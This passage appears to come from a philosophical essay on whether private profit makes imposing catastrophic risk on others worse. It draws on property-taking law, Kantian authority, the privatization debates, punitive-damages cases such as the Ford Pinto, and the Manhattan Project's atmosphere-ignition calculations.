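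The social value requirement allows profit. Drug companies run many trials to make money, and ethics committees approve them if the results would be useful. But a committee should refuse a "seeding trial", in which a company enrols patients mainly to get their doctors used to prescribing its new drug. In the matched cases, the public gets the same cheap energy from both projects, so if the benefit is large enough to justify the agency's project, it is large enough to justify the company's. If safer power stations could supply the same energy at a similar price, neither project would meet the requirement.

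A similar rule limits when American governments may take land. A government may take private property for public use if it pays the owner, but it may not take one person's property solely to give it to another private party, even at a fair price. The best-known case is *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). New London, a struggling city in Connecticut, wanted to clear a neighbourhood for offices, new homes and a hotel, and hoped to gain more than a thousand jobs. Susette Kelo and some of her neighbours refused to sell. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the general benefits of economic growth counted as a public use.

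Justice Kennedy, who voted with the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court case, warned that the Constitution would still forbid a transfer meant to favour particular private parties, with "only incidental or pretextual public benefits". Justice O'Connor thought the ruling left nearly all property open to seizure and would let a state replace any Motel 6 with a Ritz-Carlton. The plan at issue in the case later fell through, and the land stood empty for years.

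Even O'Connor accepted that a government may take land for a private railway that has to serve the public, so neither side thought private profit ruled out a public purpose. The rule forbids imposing a burden for private gain alone, even if the victim is paid. If the same is true of risk, giving the herder her dollar would not justify a project that benefited only its owners.

Kelo lost her house because public officials had decided that the city needed the land. If a developer had demolished the house on its own initiative, its public purpose would have been no defence, even if it had followed the same plan and paid her the same compensation.

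### Private gain from public power

People often object to private gain from public office even when it does no damage. Stark (2014), in *Beyond Quid Pro Quo*, cites an objection in a US House of Representatives ethics manual to members profiting from their position, whether or not they do their jobs any worse. Few people would object to a baker profiting from baking. Officials are different because they hold their power on other people's behalf.

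This suggests a way profit could matter. If only a public official may decide to endanger everyone alive, a director who makes that decision for money is like someone who pretends to be a judge and charges a fee for each conviction. The fee seems to make the pretence worse, but the impostor would have no right to convict anyone even without it.

Politicians have private aims too, so a state agency doesn't have a public purpose simply because it has no shareholders. A president might approve the energy project because it will win him votes. That motive is partly self-interested, although winning votes by giving people what they want is also how democracy is supposed to work. Roisman (2023) tries to distinguish a president's public-interested motives from his personal ones, and proposes a standard for decisions that mix the two.

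### Deciding in everyone's name

States tax people, imprison them and settle their disputes, and no private person may do these things to strangers. *Three Defects in the State of Nature* (Ripstein, 2009) sets out Immanuel Kant's explanation of how a state could have such powers. Kant starts from freedom, which he understands as independence from other people's choices. As Ripstein explains in *Authority and Coercion*, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because he can act only as the master allows.

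Kant's main example is property. If you take possession of unowned land, everyone else comes under a new duty to keep off it, even while you are away. Kant calls your decision *unilateral* and holds that such a decision cannot bind others by itself. It binds them only if an *omnilateral* will, the united will of everyone, has given people the power to acquire land. A benefit to everyone would not be enough, since nobody may force others into an arrangement merely because it benefits them.

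The energy project does not fit this example very well. Ripstein distinguishes placing people under new obligations from changing the circumstances in which they act. If you buy a rare stamp that other collectors were saving for, you disappoint them but give them no new duties. Similarly, the company makes the herder's life slightly more dangerous but gives her no new duties.

Another part of Kant's account fits better. People who agree about what rights they have may still disagree about how those rights apply to a particular case, and neither side may settle the dispute by imposing its own judgement. The right not to be put at risk produces many such disputes, because it is hard to say when a risk is large enough to forbid. When the company's directors decide that a one-in-a-million risk is low enough, they settle the matter for 8 billion people, many of whom could reasonably disagree.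 Kant thought this problem would arise "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be", so a charity has no more right to decide than the company.

In *The Case Against Privatization*, Dorfman and Harel (2012) argue that private contractors cannot run prisons or fight wars on a state's behalf, even if they follow its orders exactly. Punishment is meant to express a society's condemnation of a crime, and they think a contractor's acts do not count as the state's. In *Reclaiming the Public*, they develop this into a theory of institutions that act in citizens' name as well as for their benefit.

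Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, explains how officials are supposed to act in the public's name. They defer to the community's point of view instead of their own. To do so, they must belong to a group that works out together what the public interest requires, and politicians must be able to intervene in its work. If this works, the officials' decisions count as the citizens' own, and citizens share responsibility for them. Volokh is not convinced. A friend who tries hard to choose a present you would like has still bought it *for* you, and you didn't choose it. Acting in the name of millions of people who disagree with one another would be harder still.

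In 2009 the Israeli Supreme Court struck down a law allowing private prisons. The court held that a prison company's economic motives would violate prisoners' human rights even if the company treated them exactly as a public prison would. Volokh thinks this assumes that companies care only about profit and public bodies only about the public. Former prison officers who care about doing a good job might run the company, while the staff of the public prison might care only about their pay.

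Dorfman and Harel's argument does not depend on greed and would exclude a charity as well as a company. But electricity is not much like punishment, since it works just as well whoever supplies it. For ordinary services, *Against Privatization as Such* (Dorfman and Harel 2015) makes the milder objection that widespread privatization erodes citizens' sense of shared responsibility. To apply the stronger objection to the energy project, a critic would have to say that the decision to risk everyone's lives must be public, even if the electricity supply need not be.

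Profit matters more to Cordelli, in *The Privatized State*. As Volokh sets out her view, one party acts in another's name only if it meets four conditions:

1. The other party has validly authorized it to act.
2. It acts intentionally.
3. It does not act for reasons that its role excludes.
4. It stays within the task, on a reasonable interpretation of what the other party meant.

Cordelli's example is WorkOpts, a firm that contracted with American states to deliver welfare services. It had to serve 1,200 people a year and find jobs for at least 10% of them, but its parent company also demanded a profit of 8%. Caseworkers ended up with far less time for each person. The managers formally kept to the contract, but Cordelli denies that they acted in the government's name, because a government's agents may not count profit as a reason when deciding how to treat people on welfare.

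If Cordelli is right, seeking profit can deprive a company of authority it might otherwise have had, but so can other private aims, such as a charity's wish to win converts. She also allows that people with different motives can intend the same thing. An engineer at the agency who works only for her salary can still act in the public's name, as long as she decides how much danger to accept on public grounds. So the problem arises when money influences the decision about risk, and people can earn money from the project without letting that happen.

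### Whether a licence is enough

If the company lacks authority, the state might be able to give it some. Kant's landowner acts on his own initiative, but under a power that everyone has given him. Similarly, a legislature could debate the energy project, decide that a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable and license the company to run it on those terms. The state would then have decided to expose people to the risk, and the company would only carry out the decision. New London did something like this when it authorized a private non-profit body to take the houses in the city's name.

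Much depends on how much the licence leaves the company to decide. If it covers one reactor, fixes the level of risk and lets inspectors shut the reactor down, the company has little left to decide. A licence to run any project that the directors consider safe enough would let them make the decision that needed public authority. Having no licence is worse. A company may break no law by using a new technology that the law does not mention, but legislators who have never heard of the danger have not decided that people should bear it.

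Even a detailed licence can't settle every decision in advance, such as whether an odd temperature reading justifies an expensive shutdown. Cordelli would expect the company's staff to interpret their instructions with profit in mind. Icardi, in a review also titled *The Privatized State*, adds her own worry that governments which outsource many of their functions lose track of what happens to citizens and lose practical control over it. Skilled officials may leave for the private sector, until the government has to hire one company to monitor another. A company that expects to make $10 billion also has a strong incentive to lobby for a lenient licence.

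Volokh replies by imagining a clever advocate of privatization who writes a better contract after every failure. A licence could require open records and public hearings, and oblige directors to put safety ahead of shareholders. A company that dislikes these terms can refuse them. Cordelli's account gives this reply some support. She admits that officials also have wide discretion and may impose their private judgement on citizens unless other institutions restrain them.

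*Must States Do It Themselves?* defends delegation more boldly, arguing that a state which consistently fails to protect people's rights has a reason to give coercive powers to someone who would protect those rights better, possibly even a private developer running a semi-autonomous city. On that view, a careful company could have a better claim to run the reactor than an incompetent agency.

A strict licence could therefore give the company almost as much authority as the agency, and its owners could still profit. Someone who thinks the licensed company is much worse than the agency must object to its motive or its share of the gains.

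### Individual and collective consent

The most direct way to get permission to endanger the herder would be to ask her. Doctors ask each patient before an operation and don't operate on those who refuse. But the herder can't individually opt out of the risk of a global catastrophe, so the company would have to cancel the project to respect her refusal, which would give her a veto.

Such vetoes would probably stop a global project even if hardly anyone wanted to use one. Suppose that each of 8 billion people has only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is:

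(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0003

This is about one in 3,000. In practice, some people would also refuse as a bargaining tactic, since the last person to sign could demand most of the profits. About a quarter of people are children under fifteen, who could not give informed consent.

Häggström cites Hansson's view that we should speak of informed consent only where people have a veto, because anything weaker would leave them unable to opt out. The company might claim instead that everyone *would* agree if they thought about it carefully. On Ripstein's reading, Kant rejects this justification too, because no private person may force people to do something they have not actually agreed to, even if they would have agreed.

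Collective consent gives each person a part in the decision without giving anyone control over it. A small-scale version exists in American medicine, where rules since 1996 have let researchers test some emergency treatments on patients who cannot consent. The treatment must offer those patients a prospect of benefit, and the researchers must first consult the local community and tell the public about the trial. Local residents cannot veto the trial, but they can object while the plan can still change.

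A risk to everyone alive calls for a more demanding standard. Häggström thinks the public could consent to AI companies' plans only through elections in which the danger was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. By that standard, a government that won office on its tax policy could not claim that voters had accepted the energy project.

A majority vote may still be unfair to the people who lose it. Cordelli thinks citizens in a legitimate democracy should offer each other reasons and nobody should belong to a permanent minority. If a country always puts its dangerous reactors in the same province, the residents have not consented just because they were outvoted each time. Cordelli also proposes that the boards of government agencies include members of the public, chosen by lot from the people whose rights or duties a regulation would change. These members could veto regulations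 that neglected relevant interests. A board for the energy project could include people like the herder.

Volokh asks why decisions by people chosen by lot would not also be unilateral. He also finds Cordelli's ideal very far from American politics, where many voters think the other side is evil and just want their own side to win. Cordelli answers that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that a developed democracy can have enough of it. But an agency with only some of the authority the ideal requires has less of an advantage over a company that has none.

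### Foreigners without a vote

Suppose the herder lives abroad. She has no vote in the state that endangers her, and neither do most of the other people at risk. Even India, the most populous country, has less than a fifth of the world's population. If a country with 100 million voters approved the project by 51% to 49%, those who voted for it would be about 0.6% of the people at risk.

The herder is not a citizen of the agency's state, so its officials do not act in her name. According to Ripstein, Kant compares the international order to a voluntary association, because any state may leave an alliance that it thinks endangers it. No lawmaker has authority over all states and speaks for everyone, so the agency's decision is as unilateral towards the herder as the company's. On Dorfman and Harel's theory, the agency's citizens would also share responsibility for putting her in danger, which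 might make her more resentful rather than less.

If the agency says that it is working for all of humanity, it may have no better claim to pursue cheap energy than the charity. Dorfman and Harel think only a state can fight for a state's own interests. They exclude wars with aims that are independent of any state, such as humanitarian interventions, because they think it does not matter who fights them. Cheap energy for humanity looks like an aim of that kind.

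A better reply for the agency is that states can make agreements with each other. The herder's government could accept the risk by treaty in return for a share of the electricity and the right to send its own inspectors. A treaty could also cover a private company. States already answer for some of the harm that companies do across borders. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for the damage that fumes from a privately owned smelter had done to land in the United States.

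A treaty signed by most governments would come closer to collective consent than any national vote. It still might not amount to the herder's consent, particularly if she lives under a dictator who signs because he wants the electricity. Without any agreement, the agency has no more authority over her than the company does. It has a much stronger claim to authority over people who can vote for or against the government that controls it.

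### Programmes that voters don't know about

Secrecy can leave citizens with as little say as foreigners. Citizens can't vote against a project they don't know about, and wartime governments have hidden very dangerous projects even from most legislators. Cordelli thinks people must be able to judge whether their government is legitimate, and therefore treats publicity as an important complement to legitimacy. In Dorfman and Harel's theory, politicians must be able to guide what officials do, but if only a handful of ministers know about a programme, no other politicians can help guide it.

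A defender of secret programmes can reasonably say that voters consent to many of them in advance. People know that their country has spies, and they elect representatives to supervise them without expecting to read the files. But a patient who asks her surgeon to spare her the details has not agreed to let him remove a lung, and a general tolerance of official secrets does not seem to include permission to risk killing everyone.

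The government could ask for approval afterwards instead. Cordelli's fourth condition allows this, since a later review can confirm that an agent stayed within its task. But if the project causes extinction, nobody will be left to review it. If it succeeds, the public will judge it knowing that nothing went wrong, like people who approve of leaving the bridge unreinforced because the transport got across.

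None of this gives a company more authority. A firm that hides its research from competitors hasn't sought voters' approval either, and Cordelli thinks private organizations have a stronger claim than civil servants to resist intrusive regulation. Secrecy only weakens the agency's claim to differ from a company.

### States that seek power

Some public purposes, such as conquest, are worse than making money, even though they might serve the community that pursues them very well. Suppose the agency wants cheap energy for a weapon that would let its government dictate terms to neighbouring countries, including the herder's. She would then bear a risk of death for a project that would put her under a foreign power if it succeeded. The company only wants to sell electricity, which she can refuse to buy. People raise a similar worry about proposals for public AI projects, since a government may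 want the technology in order to dominate its rivals.

Kantians would deny that a state has authority to run such a project. They think the state exists to secure people's independence from one another, and that submitting to a powerful warlord would violate that independence. Cordelli similarly thinks citizens of a democracy should not vote for purposes that contradict equal freedom, such as making gay sex a crime, but voters sometimes do. In a review of her book, Harel imagines a democracy of cat-lovers and dog-lovers who oppress each other whenever they win power. He concludes that a democratic vote does not guarantee that a law represents everyone.

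Cordelli could also point out that people call a public body corrupt when it serves private ends, because it is betraying its purpose, whereas a company that seeks profit is behaving normally. She thinks this makes public bodies easier to reform. Volokh objects that Cordelli compares states as they might become with companies as they are. The herder faces the state that exists, and it would be little comfort to her that its officials were betraying their purpose.

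Companies can seek power too. If the energy company became a country's only supplier, it could threaten to cut off the electricity unless the government weakened its safety rules. Residents would then have a complaint about domination as well as the danger, even if the company charged them a fair price.

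## How the law treats harm done for profit

In many countries, a court can make a defendant pay more because it broke the law for money. Courts sometimes do this to discourage others (deterrence) or to take away money the defendant should not have (removal of gains). Neither purpose implies that the act was worse than the same act done without a profit motive. To use the law as evidence that profit makes a wrong worse, a critic of profit needs a rule that raises the penalty because someone who seeks profit is more culpable.

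### Punishing profit and punishing officials

*Rookes v Barnard (No 1)* (1964), decided by the House of Lords, is the leading English case on exemplary damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish and deter. Rookes had left his union, and his employer, the airline BOAC, gave him notice after three men threatened a strike that would have broken the staff's contracts. The Lords agreed that the men had wronged him, but Lord Devlin thought the facts did not justify exemplary damages. He limited these damages to two kinds of wrong, except where a statute allows them.

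Some defendants expect a wrong to be profitable even after paying compensation. If a publisher thinks a libel will earn £50,000 and cost £20,000 in damages, he still expects to gain £30,000 by printing it. Devlin thought courts should sometimes teach such people "that tort does not pay". He included people who take something they covet because they don't want to pay the owner's price.

The other kind is oppressive, arbitrary or unconstitutional action by servants of the government. Devlin traced exemplary damages back to 1763, when officials searched the house of John Wilkes, a politician, under a warrant that named no suspect. They also held a printer for about six hours, though they treated him civilly. Nobody had arrested the printer for money, but the jury awarded him £300, and the judge upheld the award even though he thought £20 might have been enough for the injury.

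Devlin refused to extend this category to powerful companies. A company that uses its power illegally must pay for the harm, but he did not think courts should punish it just for being the stronger party. He thought officials were different because they are also servants of the people and must always put their duty to serve first. English law therefore treats official power as a possible aggravating factor in its own right. i-law's *Kuddus v Chief Constable of Leicestershire Constabulary* describes a policeman who forged a man's signature to withdraw his complaint about a £6,000 theft. In 2001 the House of Lords allowed the man to continue seeking exemplary damages, as the Law Gazette reported, though the policeman had apparently made no profit.

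Seeking a profit is not enough to make a company liable to exemplary damages. In *Manson v Associated Newspapers Ltd* (1965), Mr Justice Widgery explained that a newspaper is not liable to them just because it makes a mistake while publishing for profit. It must have set out to profit from the publication and ignored the damages because they would be small in comparison. The defendant need not have calculated the amounts exactly. In *Broome v Cassell* (1972), a libel case about a book, the jury awarded £25,000 in exemplary damages, according to the judgment on BAILII, an online law archive. The Lords described a defendant who knows he may have to pay damages but goes ahead because he thinks he will still benefit (*Exemplary Damages Award in Defamation* quotes the passage).

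If English law applied to the matched cases, the herder would have to show that the company had made this kind of calculation. If she sued the agency, she would have to show that its officials had acted oppressively or outside their powers, but not that anyone had gained.

### Grimshaw v. Ford

American courts call such awards punitive damages. Ford had to pay them in the case behind the popular Pinto story, in which a manufacturer weighs lives against the price of a repair. According to Justice Tamura's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway in May 1972 and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later. Her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns and needed years of surgery.

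Ford wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The styling put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a collision, and in Ford's own tests the tank ruptured at 21 miles per hour. A rubber "flak suit" to protect the tank would have cost $4, and a nylon bladder inside the tank between $5.25 and $8. For $15.30 a car, less than 1% of the target price, Ford could have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car the size of the one that hit Gray, which had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour.

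Harley Copp, a former executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers knew about the danger and the cheap remedies, and went ahead to save money. Tamura also relied on a report that managers discussed in April 1971, which recommended saving $10.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add flak suits or bladders to the affected models. The appeal court's account is not neutral, because Ford was challenging a jury's verdict and the court had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to Grimshaw.

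The jury gave Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation, after deductions for earlier settlements, and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge thought the punitive damages were excessive, partly because they were 44 times the compensation, and ordered a new trial unless Grimshaw accepted $3.5 million instead. Both sides appealed, and Tamura's court left the reduced award in place. The reduced award was less than 0.05% of Ford's net worth and about a third of the savings projected in the 1971 report.

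Ford argued that it had not acted with "malice", as California law required, because it had not intended to hurt anyone. The court replied that conscious disregard for other people's safety was enough. A manager who ignored the crash tests because he loved the car's shape would also have met that standard, so Ford's liability for punitive damages did not depend on its desire for profit. When Tamura considered whether the award was too large, he called Ford's conduct reprehensible and complained that it had disregarded public safety "in order to maximize corporate profits". This part of the opinion best supports the view that profit makes such conduct worse. But he explained punitive damages for dangerous products mainly as a deterrent. A manufacturer may otherwise find it cheaper to compensate the injured than to fix a defect, and the federal fine for a related series of safety violations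 could not exceed $800,000.

Gray's family received compensation but no punitive damages, because California did not allow them in wrongful death claims. Her estate could have claimed them because she had lived for three days. If she had died at once, with her property undamaged, nobody could have claimed them for her death. Under the same rules, a company whose project killed everyone instantly would owe no punitive damages for the deaths, even if a court still existed to hear the claim.

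### What the Pinto memo showed

Most people who have heard of the case know it through a different document. *Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977) accused Ford of waiting eight years to make the car safer because its cost-benefit analysis had shown that earlier changes would not be profitable. The magazine also printed the memo's table, the source of the figures in the popular story, as *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). The reprint keeps the original heading, which refers to a "static rollover test", although Gray's car had not rolled over.

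Gary Schwartz, a law professor, examined the story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). According to WardsAuto's summary of his findings, the memo was meant only for regulators and did not discuss what Ford might have to pay in lawsuits. It also dates from 1973, so it can't have guided the design of a car that burned in 1972. Schwartz still thought the jury's verdict was plausible on the other evidence.

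Simons attributes the memo's figure of $200,000 per death to a federal agency, but Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, traces it to what courts typically awarded a dead person's estate. The two accounts may be compatible, because both the regulators' figure and the awards consisted largely of lost earnings. Viscusi thinks the figure was far too low either way, because lost earnings measure what a family needs after a death, whereas a company deciding whether to prevent one should ask what people would pay to reduce the risk. By 2015 the US Department of Transportation was using $9.1 million per death.

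The famous memo is weak evidence of a profit motive because it compares costs and benefits for society as a whole, as a government agency might. The 1971 report is stronger evidence because the savings in it would go to Ford. The passages the court quotes from the report do not assign a monetary value to a life, but they recommend delay while the company looks for a cheaper alternative. The critic's complaint therefore applies much better to this report than to the memo.

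### Deterrence and the removal of gains

If courts punish companies to deter them, the size of a company's profit may not matter much. Suppose that a defect does $1 million of harm to each victim, but only one victim in four manages to sue successfully. If each successful claimant gets $1 million, the company pays an average of only $250,000 per victim. To make it take the whole harm into account, a court would have to award:

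$1,000,000 ÷ 1/4 = $4,000,000

The extra $3 million makes up for the claims that never reach court. The sum depends on the harm and on the chance of escaping payment, and it would be the same for a charity with a large bank account. Viscusi similarly says that penalties should be higher if a company can hide what it did.

Viscusi's main example is General Motors, which failed to report a faulty ignition switch that it linked to 13 deaths. The government fined it $35 million in 2014, the most the law allowed. Viscusi calculates that the fine should have been $9.1 million per death, or about $118 million in total, which is more than the estimated $100 million cost of a recall.

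Punishing companies for comparing money with safety may also make people less safe. Viscusi describes several cases after the Pinto in which juries punished car makers that had carried out a risk analysis. One jury ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million over a door latch that would have cost 50 cents more per vehicle, though the award was overturned on appeal. Jurors in these cases see a dead person and a cheap part, and find it hard to imagine how the decision looked before the accident. His mock jurors reacted similarly. He believes companies learned to stop writing such analyses. The investigators' report on GM's ignition switch mentions no safety study, and describes the "GM nod", with which managers agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. Other things could explain GM's attitude to safety, so the link to earlier verdicts is conjecture, but the possibility is a reason not to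 treat a written calculation as proof of greed.

Removing gains is a different aim. If a company makes $5 million by doing $1 million of harm, it can compensate its victims in full and still profit from carrying on. Taking the whole $5 million leaves it with no reason to continue, so this remedy suits acts that the law wants to stop altogether. Taking the gain doesn't imply that the company behaved worse than someone who did the same harm without profiting, since people sometimes have to give back money they received by an innocent mistake.

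American judges have separated these aims in another case about Ford. The company had resold a used car without disclosing repairs to its transmission, and the jury awarded the buyers $17,811.60 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. The buyers argued that Ford earned millions of dollars a year in California from the same practice. In 2005 the California Supreme Court refused to let one pair of buyers collect Ford's profits from all its customers, but it allowed courts to consider how widespread and profitable the practice was when judging how reprehensible Ford had been. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2007. As Justice Nares explains in *Buell-Wilson v. Ford*, juries may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, but may treat that harm as a sign of how reprehensible its conduct was. The California ruling gives the critic some support because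 it lets profitability count towards blame, but a company that repeats a fraud because it is profitable has also defrauded more people.

### Gain in criminal sentencing

Criminal law is a better source of judgments about culpability. Under the Federal Death Penalty Act of 1994, an American jury may sentence a murderer to death only if it finds at least one aggravating factor listed in the statute. One is killing for payment or in the expectation of anything of monetary value. Others include torture and the killing of especially vulnerable victims. The list as a whole is meant to pick out the worst murders, though deterrence may be part of the reason for including killing for profit.

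Federal appeal courts have held that this factor applies only when the killer expects to gain from the killing itself, so a robber who shoots a witness does not automatically qualify. A hired killer is paid for a death, whereas the energy company would lose everything if the herder died in the catastrophe, so the factor does not cover the company. Another factor on the list, creating a grave risk of death to people other than the victim, does not depend on money.

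The sentencing guideline for health and safety offences in England and Wales, in force since 2016, is closer to the matched cases, because these offences consist of exposing people to risk, and prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone was hurt. The judge first considers how culpable the organisation was and how serious and how likely the possible harm was. The judge can then increase the fine for aggravating factors, including "cost-cutting at the expense of safety".

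The judge has already taken the size of the risk into account by this stage, so cost-cutting must count for some other reason. The most natural reason is that knowingly endangering people to save money is worse than endangering them through muddle. This is the best legal support for the argument from disrespect, but it applies to public bodies too. A city council that stops inspecting its lifts to balance its budget has cut costs at the expense of safety, even though it has no shareholders.

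The guideline is more lenient towards public bodies in one respect, since judges should normally reduce a fine substantially if it would seriously affect a public or charitable body's services. That rule protects patients and pupils from losing services because of a manager's offence, and it would be hard to explain as a judgment that the body had done less wrong. For companies, the fine should punish, deter and remove any gain from the offence, so that breaking the law is never cheaper than taking precautions. A judge who fines a company more heavily than a council may therefore think that they behaved equally badly.

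### Mercenaries

The laws of war contain a rule that mentions the motive of private gain explicitly. Article 47 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which states adopted in 1977, denies mercenaries the right to be treated as combatants or prisoners of war. An enemy who captures an ordinary soldier may not prosecute him just for fighting, but a mercenary has no such protection. To count as one, a person must meet every part of a long definition:

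- Someone has specially recruited him to fight in the conflict, and he takes a direct part in it.
- He fights essentially for private gain, and one side has promised him much more than it pays its own soldiers of similar rank.
- He is not a national or resident of either side, or a member of its armed forces, and no other state has sent him on official duty.

A soldier who joins his country's army only for the wages is not a mercenary under this definition. Nor is a foreigner in the French Foreign Legion, because he belongs to the armed forces of a state. Greed therefore counts against a fighter only if he is also an outsider with no official position, so the rule seems to be about authority as much as motive. It also had a political purpose, since newly independent African states had suffered from foreign mercenaries in the 1960s and wanted to discourage them.

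Cécile Fabre argues in *In Defence of Mercenarism* (2010) that people who may fight in a just war may also sell their services to those who need defending, partly because individuals should be free to choose their occupation. If a small country under attack cannot raise enough soldiers, forbidding it to hire any would leave its people defenceless. Regular soldiers often enlist for pay too, and few people think this makes it wrong for them to fight. Fabre thinks the justice of a war matters far more than a fighter's reasons for joining it.

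Her argument resembles the earlier point about the vaccine maker, whose greed was no reason to withdraw a vaccine that saved thousands of lives. It is less effective against the view that an unjust killing is worse when the killer did it for money. But anyone who holds that view would have to say the same about a conscript who stays in an unjust war for a promotion, whom Article 47 does not cover.

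### Protection for governments and nuclear companies

The law has sometimes been harder on companies than on the state, and it also protects states from claims that would ruin a company. In the United States, people could not sue the federal government for negligence without its consent, which it gave in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The Act rules out punitive damages and excludes claims about a "discretionary function", broadly a decision that calls for a policy judgment, even if an official abused that discretion.

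People who had lived downwind of nuclear tests lost their case because of this exception. During the 1950s and early 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission exploded about a hundred nuclear devices above ground in Nevada, and fallout drifted over nearby towns. In *Allen v. United States*, nearly 1,200 people sued over cancers and deaths. A federal judge in Utah found for some of them in 1984 because the Commission had carelessly failed to warn residents or measure their exposure properly. An appeal court overturned his decision in 1987, holding that the choice of safety measures was a matter of policy. Judge Monroe McKay agreed with the result but remarked that the rule that the king can do no wrong had survived for two centuries after Americans got rid of their king. Congress later set up payments for some of the victims.

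The usual reason for the exception is that judges shouldn't second-guess choices that belong to elected politicians and their officials. The appeal court applied it without finding that the Commission had treated the residents well. Because the reason concerns only who should decide and who may review the decision, someone can accept it and still think the Commission wronged its neighbours as badly as any company could have. If a private firm had spread the same fallout on its own initiative, the residents could have gone to a jury and perhaps won punitive damages.

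A profit-making company can sometimes share the state's protection from liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot sued the maker of a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, so that water pressure held it shut after a crash at sea. The Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for such a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. The manufacturer profited from the helicopter, but the Court attributed the design decision to the government. This fits the view that a detailed licence can give a company much of a government agency's standing, however much its owners earn.

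The law also limits the liability of nuclear power companies. In the 1950s, insurers would not cover the worst accidents, and investors would not build reactors without insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the total liability for one accident to $560 million. The limit is now about $16 billion, most of which would come from a levy on all the country's reactor operators. In return, victims of a major accident do not have to prove that anyone was careless. The Supreme Court upheld the limit in 1978, noting that Congress had promised to consider further help after a disaster that exceeded it.

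The Act encourages profit because Congress wanted private firms to take on the risk. This can leave the people exposed worse off than they would be under a state monopoly that pays its victims in full. If an accident killed 100 million people, a liability limit of $16 billion would provide $160 for each death, so a company weighing its profits against its liability would take almost none of the harm into account.

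## The Manhattan Project as a risk imposed by a state

The Manhattan Project is the closest real counterpart to the state agency in the matched cases. The US Army ran it from 1942 until the end of 1946, mostly under General Leslie Groves, and the company that made its plutonium refused to take a profit. Some of the project's physicists worried, at least for a while, that the bomb might kill everyone alive. If private profit is the main thing wrong with risking other people's lives, this risk should be much less objectionable than one imposed by a company.

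### Whether the air would burn

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the danger that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He was in Berkeley, where Robert Oppenheimer had gathered a few theorists to think about how a bomb might work. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber. Teller wanted to use a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, to start fusion in a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusion joins light nuclei and releases energy. If the bomb's heat could ignite deuterium, it might also ignite the nitrogen that makes up most of the air.

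In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Oppenheimer then "got quite excited" and went to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller was soon convinced, and Oppenheimer too once he got back. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024) report in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Oppenheimer and Compton had decided they needed more experiments to be sure.

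The fullest surviving version of the argument is a secret report by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin. It treats the air much as one might treat damp wood, which keeps burning only if each part that catches fire produces more heat than it loses:

1. The explosion heats the air around it, and some of the nitrogen nuclei collide and fuse. Each reaction releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy.
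2. The particles that come out of the reaction collide with other nuclei and keep the air hot.
3. Some of the energy passes to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.
4. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They supposed that the nuclei reacted whenever they touched, that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV, and that all this energy stayed where the reaction had released it. They then calculated a safety factor:

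safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

The factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, so the reaction would always die out. But it fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at around 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke point out that real explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees. The physicists also calculated that a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to the dangerous temperature, which would take far more fuel than any bomb contained.

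"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" judged it "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but left open a remote chance that the air might burn in some less simple way. It recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

### What the physicists knew in July 1945

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made that recommendation in the last sentence of a report dated August 1946, more than a year after the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, so nobody at the test could have ignored it. The recommendation has become famous partly because it seems so reckless to read it and then explode a bomb, which is how Häggström tells the story. He compares it with an AI company that called for more research into the dangers of a model and released the model anyway.

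In July 1945 the project had Bethe's estimate from 1942 and Konopinski's further calculations from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Konopinski and Teller also seem to have written an earlier report on the subject in 1943. The project had no measurement of how easily nitrogen fuses, and Wiescher and Langanke think this meant that nobody could rule ignition out completely.

Bethe disagreed. He told Horgan that it had been "absolutely clear" before the test that nothing of the kind would happen. But soon after the war, according to Time, he had told a Senate committee only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In October 1945, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the first test had been riskier in this respect than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the earlier conclusions had depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was trying to win support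 for the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the earlier risk look larger.

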